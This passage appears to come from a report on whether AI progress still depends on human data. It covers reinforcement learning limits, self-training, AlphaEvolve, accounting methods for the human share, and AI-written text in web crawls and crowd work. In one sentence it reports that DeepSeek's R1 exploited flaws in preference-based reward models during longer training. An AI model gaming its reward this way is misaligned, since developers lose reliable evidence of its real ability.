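| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

A base model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to very hard questions. In an easy mathematics dataset, the base model answered 25 of these questions correctly and had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with valid solutions for 23. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's performance there. The base model also tended to assign high probability to the trained models' solutions.

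In contrast, a student trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. A teacher can supply steps that the student would almost never have tried, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce those steps only after the student tries them.

#### Longer runs and lost abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems, but that training for too long can make it fail at others it used to solve.

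Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model can almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts), but it can make the model's solutions less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

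Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. But more problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain in the overall score. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes extend what a model solves in practice, but weaker evidence that the base model could never have found the new solutions. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been very difficult.

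Losses aren't inevitable either. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces them mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach before enough examples of the right one have appeared. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no overall loss in a small OLMo 2 model on school mathematics. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems, so there was little room to discover new abilities.

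In the trillion-parameter run, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept improving. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model first discovers new solutions and then learns to produce them more reliably. They also call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound". The levelling-off is consistent with such a bound but doesn't prove it exists, since harder problems or a different way of exploring might have produced further gains.

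Making a model more reliable can also let it solve problems that it practically never could before, even if it could already get each step right some of the time. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time.

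### Self-training without a stronger teacher

Two papers from May 2026 used neither a stronger teacher nor an outside verifier. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) took questions from an existing dataset and discarded the answers. Qwen3-4B, a small model that could already reason at length, wrote up to eight solutions to each question. It then checked each solution for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and overall correctness, and trained on those that passed.

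In the strictest version, the model ran each of the three checks five times, and a solution had to pass all 15. If the checks were independent, and a wrong solution passed each one 60% of the time and a correct one 97% of the time, about 1 in 2,000 wrong solutions would survive, compared with 63% of the correct ones. In practice, a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes, so the filter would be weaker than this.

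The model's score rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT, another mathematics contest. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points appears to be the sum of these two gains, which average about 8.4. Its gains of 11.1 points in science and 8.3 in programming also combine two tests each. Filtering clearly mattered in programming, where training on unchecked solutions made the model worse.

These checks brought in no correct answers from outside, so the improvement must come from the model being better at recognising good solutions than at producing them consistently. The method needed no new answers from people, but it still relied heavily on them indirectly, through the questions, the instructions for checking and all the model's earlier training.

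Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) also removed the questions and the checks in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They gave base models only the marker that begins a text, let them write freely from there, and trained them on about 5 million tokens of the output.

This made a 500-million-parameter Qwen model better at reasoning, mathematics and programming, though one of the gains in mathematics faded as training continued. A one-billion-parameter Llama model didn't improve in mathematics and got considerably worse at programming. Training on the same amount of ordinary human text didn't reproduce Qwen's gains, so extra training alone can't explain them.

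Unexpectedly, the small Qwen model learned most from its own text, less from that of a larger model in the same Qwen2.5 series, and even less from that of the newer, more capable Qwen3-8B. Text from Llama often did harm. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that self-training brings out abilities left over from pretraining, but only when the text suits the model. Their evidence comes from very small models, although the difference between Qwen and Llama matches the results with random rewards.

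### A result that people did not have

A model can still discover things that people don't already know. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs and automatically scores each new version, and builds on the best versions.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications with the standard method, 49 with two rounds of Volker Strassen's 1969 method, and 48 with AlphaEvolve's. The saving grows with size, because AlphaEvolve's method also works on matrices whose entries are blocks of numbers. Five rounds of it multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million using Strassen's.

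The models can't have copied this answer from human text, because every published method of this kind had needed at least 49 multiplications. This result is much stronger evidence than a high score on AIME, where the questions resemble decades of earlier problems and people already know all the answers. Yang's March 2026 thesis describes the abilities of current models as "fundamentally capped by their human creators", partly because training relies on human data. If that means a model can't go beyond human results, AlphaEvolve's method is a clear counterexample.

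The AlphaEvolve result is still compatible with heavy dependence on human data. People defined the problem, developed the surrounding mathematics, wrote the papers from which models learn the subject, and wrote the program that scored each attempt. The result also doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds, because AlphaEvolve searched with language models that had already been trained. But it shows why a "rigid upper bound" can be misleading. A base model might assign a tiny probability to every line of a new algorithm, yet nobody could run it long enough for the whole algorithm to appear.

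### The human work that developers still buy

Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. But in law, medicine or office work, often no program can check whether an answer is good, so developers pay experts to write tasks and say what a good answer should contain.

Suppose an accountant creates a fictional company's records with a duplicated invoice hidden in them. The accountant also writes a rubric that awards points for finding the duplicate, correcting the total and explaining the error. A grading model can apply the rubric to every attempt at the task. If a developer runs 16 attempts on each of ten passes through the data, the grading model can use that one rubric to produce 160 grades with no further work from the accountant. The information in those grades comes partly from the accountant and partly from what the grading model has learned.

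Developers also buy simulated workplaces, such as working copies of websites, browsers and file systems, where a model can practise a task from start to finish. People may build these environments, choose the tasks and record themselves doing the work. The model then generates its own attempts, but only in situations that somebody has set up.

Grading models are easier to fool than exact checks. In R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit their flaws. For tasks without a reliable check, a developer may therefore need more examples from people, or better rubrics, even with plenty of computing power.

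Some human work makes a model easier to use without improving its reasoning. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek hired people to rewrite some of the solutions more naturally, had a model imitate the rewrites, and had people check the results. After training on these examples and a first round of reinforcement learning, the new model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on one test). But it scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%, and needed further training to recover.

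Models also need new tasks as they improve. Once a model solves a problem on all 16 attempts, it learns nothing more from it. Tang and colleagues found that their model could solve 67.6% of a large collection of mathematics problems with fairly short solutions, and that training on too many easy problems wasted computing time. Models can write harder problems themselves when a program can check the answers, as in Absolute Zero. When a program can't, better models may increase the demand for experts, because fewer people can write a task that the model still fails.

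Developers still spend a lot on new human work, even though models can already generate almost unlimited text. By rough estimates from 2025, Scale and Surge each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, mostly from preparing data for large AI developers. That revenue covers more than reinforcement learning, and it is much less than developers spend on computing.

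## How should the human share be counted?

Developers still pay for new human work while models write more and more of the training text. Whether AI progress still depends on people is therefore partly a matter of what one counts. There are four reasonable ways to count, and they give very different results for SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from Wikipedia articles.

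| Count | What it measures | Result for SYNTH |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Share of tokens that a person wrote | Close to 0% |
| Lineage | Share of the data that depends on human data at any earlier step | 100% |
| Removal | Ability lost after retraining without one input | Varies with the test and with what else goes |
| New work | Fresh human work that the next gain in ability needs | Little for some skills, more for new facts |

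### Who wrote the words

Counting by authorship assigns each token to whoever wrote it directly, which for nearly all of SYNTH was a model. The seed passages total about 80 million tokens, equal to 0.1% of the corpus's length. That percentage compares lengths and isn't a share of the text, because the models read the seeds and then wrote new text.

Some human-written passages reappear in the training data. *It's All Training* describes one type of example that gives the model up to ten retrieved passages and an answer that cites them. If such examples supplied a tenth of the tokens, and the passages took up half of each example (both figures are invented), these passages would make up 5% of the corpus.

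The human share also depends on whether repeated text counts once or every time. Generated text made up 55% of what Phi-4 trained on but 18% of the unique tokens.

A bigger problem is that authorship depends on who wrote the words, regardless of where the content came from, as with the rephrased sentence about California's electricity. A developer could have a model rephrase every page in a corpus and then correctly report that the result contained no human-written text. The 0.1% figure greatly understates how much SYNTH's seeds mattered, since the largest SYNTH model declined to answer about two thirds of the questions on subjects the seeds didn't cover.

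Authorship also misses human work that leaves no text behind, such as the ratings that helped Nvidia choose Nemotron-4's tuning data.

### What the words came from

All of SYNTH depends on people if the human share is counted by lineage. The pipeline produces the creative writing without a Wikipedia passage, but the models that wrote it had learned from human text. The arithmetic depends on about 3,000 existing problem templates. A program puts new numbers into them and recalculates the answers.

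The lineage count distinguishes little, because almost everything scores 100%. Phi-1 trained mostly on code that people wrote, and SYNTH's models trained on almost no human-written text, yet both score 100%. If ten generations of models each trained on the previous one's output, the last would still score 100% as long as the first had trained on human books. Even bracket sequences score 100% if the code that generates them counts as human data.

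Lineage therefore can't show change over time. It gives the same result for a developer that needs thousands of new expert solutions every year and for one that needs none. Weighting each ancestor by its contribution would help, but nobody has a good way to decide how much of a generated sentence comes from the Wikipedia passage and how much from the trillions of tokens used to train the generator.

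Lineage is more useful for questions of credit. A Wikipedia volunteer who wants to know whether a product drew on volunteers' work needs a yes or no, however many models came between the work and the product.

### Taking one input away

The removal count measures how much a model's score drops when developers leave out one input and retrain it. Suppose a model scores 60 after training on human text alone and 80 after training on both human and synthetic text. Without the human text, it would score 0, because there would have been no model to write the synthetic text.

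Removing the human text lowers the model's score by 80 points, and removing the synthetic text lowers it by 20. The two drops add up to 100 points, which is more than the model scored. The 20 points that synthetic text adds depend on both inputs, so they are counted in both drops.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total without counting anything twice. It adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one raises the score, and averages over every possible order. With v for the score, H for human text and S for synthetic text, the human part is

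½ [v(H) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(H and S) − v(S)]

If human text comes first, it adds 60 and synthetic text then adds 20. If synthetic text comes first, it adds 0 and human text then adds 80. The averages over both orders are 70 for human text and 10 for synthetic text, which sum to 80.

This split rests on several assumptions. The method gives both orders equal weight, although synthetic text can't come first. Using only the possible order, the split would be 60 and 20. The method also treats every point on the test as equally valuable, so a different test can give a very different split. The choice of what to remove matters even more, as these invented cases show.

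| Case | Human text alone | Synthetic text alone | Both | Human part | Synthetic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 0 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Harder test | 5 | 0 | 40 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Original test, but the generator stays | 60 | 70 | 80 | 35 | 45 |

In the last row, the developer removes human text from the student's training data but keeps the generator that learned from it. Synthetic text then seems to contribute more than human text, although the finished model is the same. Most published experiments work this way. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model entirely on Cosmopedia's textbooks, for instance, they removed human text from the student's training data but not from Mixtral's, and Mixtral wrote the books. Their results are good evidence about what to put in a student's training set, but they don't count the human data that reached the student through its teacher.

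SYNTH's scores allow a rough calculation. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives about 25%, the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model got 42.2% and the version trained on English Wikipedia got 26.1%. If a model with no human data anywhere behind it would only guess, the Shapley split of the 17 points above guessing is about 9 for human text and 8 for generation. On open questions, where the scores were 24.3% and 10.2%, the split is about 17 for human text and 7 for generation. These figures are only illustrative, because the two models differed in more than whether their text was generated.

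Researchers rarely do such tests properly on large models because each added input doubles the number of runs. Testing all six places where people can contribute would take 2⁶, or 64, runs. If each run took 2,379 GPU-hours, as the SYNTH model did, the total would be about 150,000 GPU-hours for a model with well under a billion parameters. That total excludes retraining Gemma and Gemini without some of their human data, which outsiders can't do. Developers can test smaller models instead, but Microsoft AI found with science and code data that the mixture that works better in a small model can work worse in a large one.

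### How much new work does the next gain need?

The new-work count measures how much work people still have to add, excluding the human work that already exists. Suppose a developer raised its model's score on accounting tasks by five points in 2024, using 10,000 hours of new expert work, and gets another five points in 2026 with 1,000 hours. The lineage count is 100% in both years, but the developer needs only a tenth as much new expert work in 2026. If it had needed 100,000 hours in 2026, it would have become more dependent on people, even if models wrote nearly all its training text.

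Counting only the new human work required is the most useful way to decide whether AI can escape the limits of human supply. Training on a text doesn't use it up, so anyone can reuse SYNTH's seed passages. The cost of old text can't hold back a developer that already has it, but a shortage of accountants to write new tasks can.

But Yu and Xiong's generators usually stopped improving their student model after three rounds of rewriting the same documents. An old stock of documents can therefore stop producing gains after a while, and the new-work count would then rise.

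The SYNTH project taught a model a new skill with little new human writing. The original SYNTH models never used external tools such as a search function. To teach this skill, the researchers started with 28,428 existing encyclopedia passages. One model used them to invent a user's request, a set of tools and the correct way to call them, while another wrote the reasoning. People designed this process, which produced 532,000 examples. After further training on a mixture of these and ordinary SYNTH text, the 600-million-parameter model scored 53.1% on a standard test of tool use. This was 3.9 points higher than Google's FunctionGemma, which is about half the size but was built for tool use.

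New work is hard to measure. Companies seldom publish the hours they buy, and a company may hire experts only because that is quicker. The count should use the least human work that would have been enough, but nobody observes that amount directly. It should also include unpaid work, such as the Copilot requests that Microsoft used as prompts. Researchers' own time is a harder case. Designing a pipeline isn't human data as defined here, and if it counted, no gain would be free of human work until models did all the research themselves.

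#### What about things that happened last week?

The best objection to this optimistic view of old text is that the world changes. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug tomorrow, no amount of rewriting today's pages will reveal the new figure. SYNTH's developers had a mild version of this problem and added 130 documents, partly to cover recent events and AI research that came after their copy of Wikipedia. They also point out that a model can't learn about giraffes by training on articles about elephants.

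New skills can pose the same problem. Nobody could have written good examples for a piece of accounting software before it existed. Likewise, the SYNTH model learned about telecommunications from technical standards, which don't cover standards written later.

New input doesn't always have to come from a person. A thermometer, a laboratory instrument or a program's output can also supply facts that no earlier text contained. AlphaEvolve, for example, ran its programs to find out which ones worked. A model can also look up a new dose without retraining. But someone still has to set and publish the dose, and only people can say what a new law requires or whether they like a new product.

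The objection therefore defeats the claim that AI needs nothing more from people, but it is much weaker against the claim that models can get better at reasoning with old text and automatic checks. A model might need thousands of new documents a year to stay current and none to improve at algebra, so the new-work count should list those two needs separately.

### Where studies of AI progress put synthetic data

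Studies of AI progress usually separate growth in computing power from everything else, which they have often called algorithmic progress. They measure algorithmic progress by how much computing a new method saves, so a method that reaches the old score with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold gain. Researchers have not agreed on where synthetic data fits in this system.

Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", which covers better algorithms and better data, and puts synthetic data and distillation under data. Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the computing needed for a given ability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that,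 so Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of it. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so Ho isn't sure this explanation fits the numbers.

One of Ho's examples shows how this accounting can hide human data. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the computing used to train BERT. But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT, so the two together took 103% of BERT's computing, along with all the human text BERT had learned from. A study that records only the student's training would show an apparent gain of more than 30 times, which matters to anyone who already has the teacher, but it would leave out the teacher's computing and the human text the teacher learned from.

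*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) also lists distillation and synthetic data under data, next to the examples that companies buy from human experts. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, tries to explain why a small model called nanochat could match GPT-2 for about $73, when GPT-2 cost around $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, fitting the software to the hardware by 2.5, and better data by 8, for a combined factor of 600.

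A commenter on the post would put synthetic data under algorithms, because better algorithms produce it. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and improved because of a better method, not because anyone collected more games. Byrnes replies that if one developer distils an old teacher into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a better teacher into one with 40 billion, the two students may score the same. The smaller model costs less to run because its teacher was better. The commenter accepts that this is mostly a data improvement, though perhaps not when the student trains on reasoning.

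The headings "Algorithms" and "Data" are both defensible, but neither shows how much a gain depends on people. "Algorithms" suits AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but it leaves out the web text that a distilled chatbot indirectly depends on. "Data" puts a doctor's new case notes, which take new human work every time, in the same category as a million answers from Claude, which may take none.

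#### Twelve times from data

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the gains. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Extrapolating from small experiments, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, mostly from the move to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They didn't compare datasets. Based on other work, they estimated the gain from data at no more than about threefold, but considered this too uncertain to include in their total.

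An experiment from September 2026 did compare datasets, and found much larger gains. It combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked by Reddit users, to the far larger UltraFineWeb. At the largest computing budget, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain.

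The result is good evidence that choosing human text carefully saves a lot of computing, at least for small models on fairly easy tests. Most of the newer datasets were selections from Common Crawl, and they differed in how well their makers had extracted and filtered the pages. The researchers didn't test generated text or new work by experts, so the result isn't evidence for synthetic data. They suspect that the choice of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer pages too.

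The two gains also overlap, as the losses did in the removal example. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but when the researchers changed the data and the design together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among model components. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, but the combined gain was 7.9 times. The percentage of progress attributed to data therefore depends on how the researcher divides the overlap.

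### Human data that a model wrote

Counting generated text as synthetic can hide the human contribution to it. The opposite mistake, counting model-written text as human, has become common since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

#### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimates that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

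| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least widely linked sites | 27.5% |

These are shares of pages, so they don't give the authorship count directly. If all pages were the same length and AI had written half the words on each affected page, it would have written about 12% of the text. A developer's own corpus may differ, because filters that favour universities and well-known sites would remove many of the affected pages.

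*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates how many English-language websites consist mainly of machine-written prose. Their share of the sites sampled from Common Crawl rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because the free detector used in the study misses text from the newest models. A commercial detector would have caught more but cost over 300 times as much.

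Even sources with a good reputation contain some AI text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora. SYNTH's seeds probably contain less AI text than new Wikipedia articles do, since most came from a list of important subjects that Wikipedia has covered for years.

#### Crowd workers and contractors

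Paying people to write doesn't guarantee human text either. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise research abstracts used a language model. They ran the task only months after ChatGPT's release.

A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a rate of about a third on Prolific, a platform for academic research. They then tested ways to prevent model use among 720 new workers. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The strictest checks caught 31 workers, of whom only 11 admitted using a model.

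The model-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human ones, but they resembled each other much more. Workers' cheating might help a developer that wants accurate summaries, but it would hurt one that wants the variety of human writing. Chatbots are especially useful for summarising, so workers may cheat less often on other kinds of work.

More recently, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Most of the 44 removed the answers, but 14% kept them without special treatment. The true rate of use is unknown because researchers can only report what they notice. Nine of the 155 people who took the full survey said they had used AI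 to fill in parts of it.

The problem has also reached the contractors who help train leading models. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors were fired for having AI do their work. The projects had explicitly banned this, according to *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The dismissals show that some contractors do this, but not how often.

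Whole tasks can have the same problem. Suppose a data company sells the accounting exercise with the duplicated invoice. A chatbot invented the records and drafted the rubric, and an accountant spent ten minutes correcting both. The buyer may record this as two hours of expert work. Judged by authorship, the task is almost entirely synthetic, and a count of new human work should include only the ten minutes. If the buyer's model improves anyway, the accountant's corrections may have been all the human input it needed.

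#### Why detectors can't settle it

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They miss some machine-written text, and they flag some human text. If the true share of AI pages is p, a detector that catches a fraction s of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of human pages will flag

p × s + (1 − p) × f

of all pages. Suppose it catches 80% and wrongly flags 3%. If it flags 21.5% of a crawl, the true share is (0.215 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 24%. If only 1% of pages were AI-written, the same detector would flag 3.8% of the crawl, and nearly four in five of the flagged pages would be human.

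Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated the false-alarm rate partly from pages crawled before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. One of their two detectors caught only 15% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so they used it only on pages with some English.

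An estimate for the whole web can therefore be fairly accurate even when the judgment of a single page isn't. He and Govindan reduced errors by judging 15 pages from each site together, and wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. One of those sites hosts the Bible. Detectors look for text that a language model can easily predict, and the Bible appears many times in models' training data.

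A developer needs to know what is in its corpus before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores each corpus on its range of vocabulary, its rare phrases and how closely three small models agree about how predictable it is. With a simple cut-off, the method raised false alarms four times as often as intended, though better calibration largely fixed this. Removing too much suspicious text also risked discarding human writing. The tests were small, used only English, and showed no loss of accuracy from training on the contaminated text.

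No detector can recover the history of a text. A doctor may dictate an original case report and have a chatbot tidy it up, or copy out a chatbot's answer by hand. A detector that relies on style might label the report synthetic and the copied answer human-written, although the report contains far more new human information. Using only text from before 2022 avoids most of this uncertainty but omits anything people have learned since.
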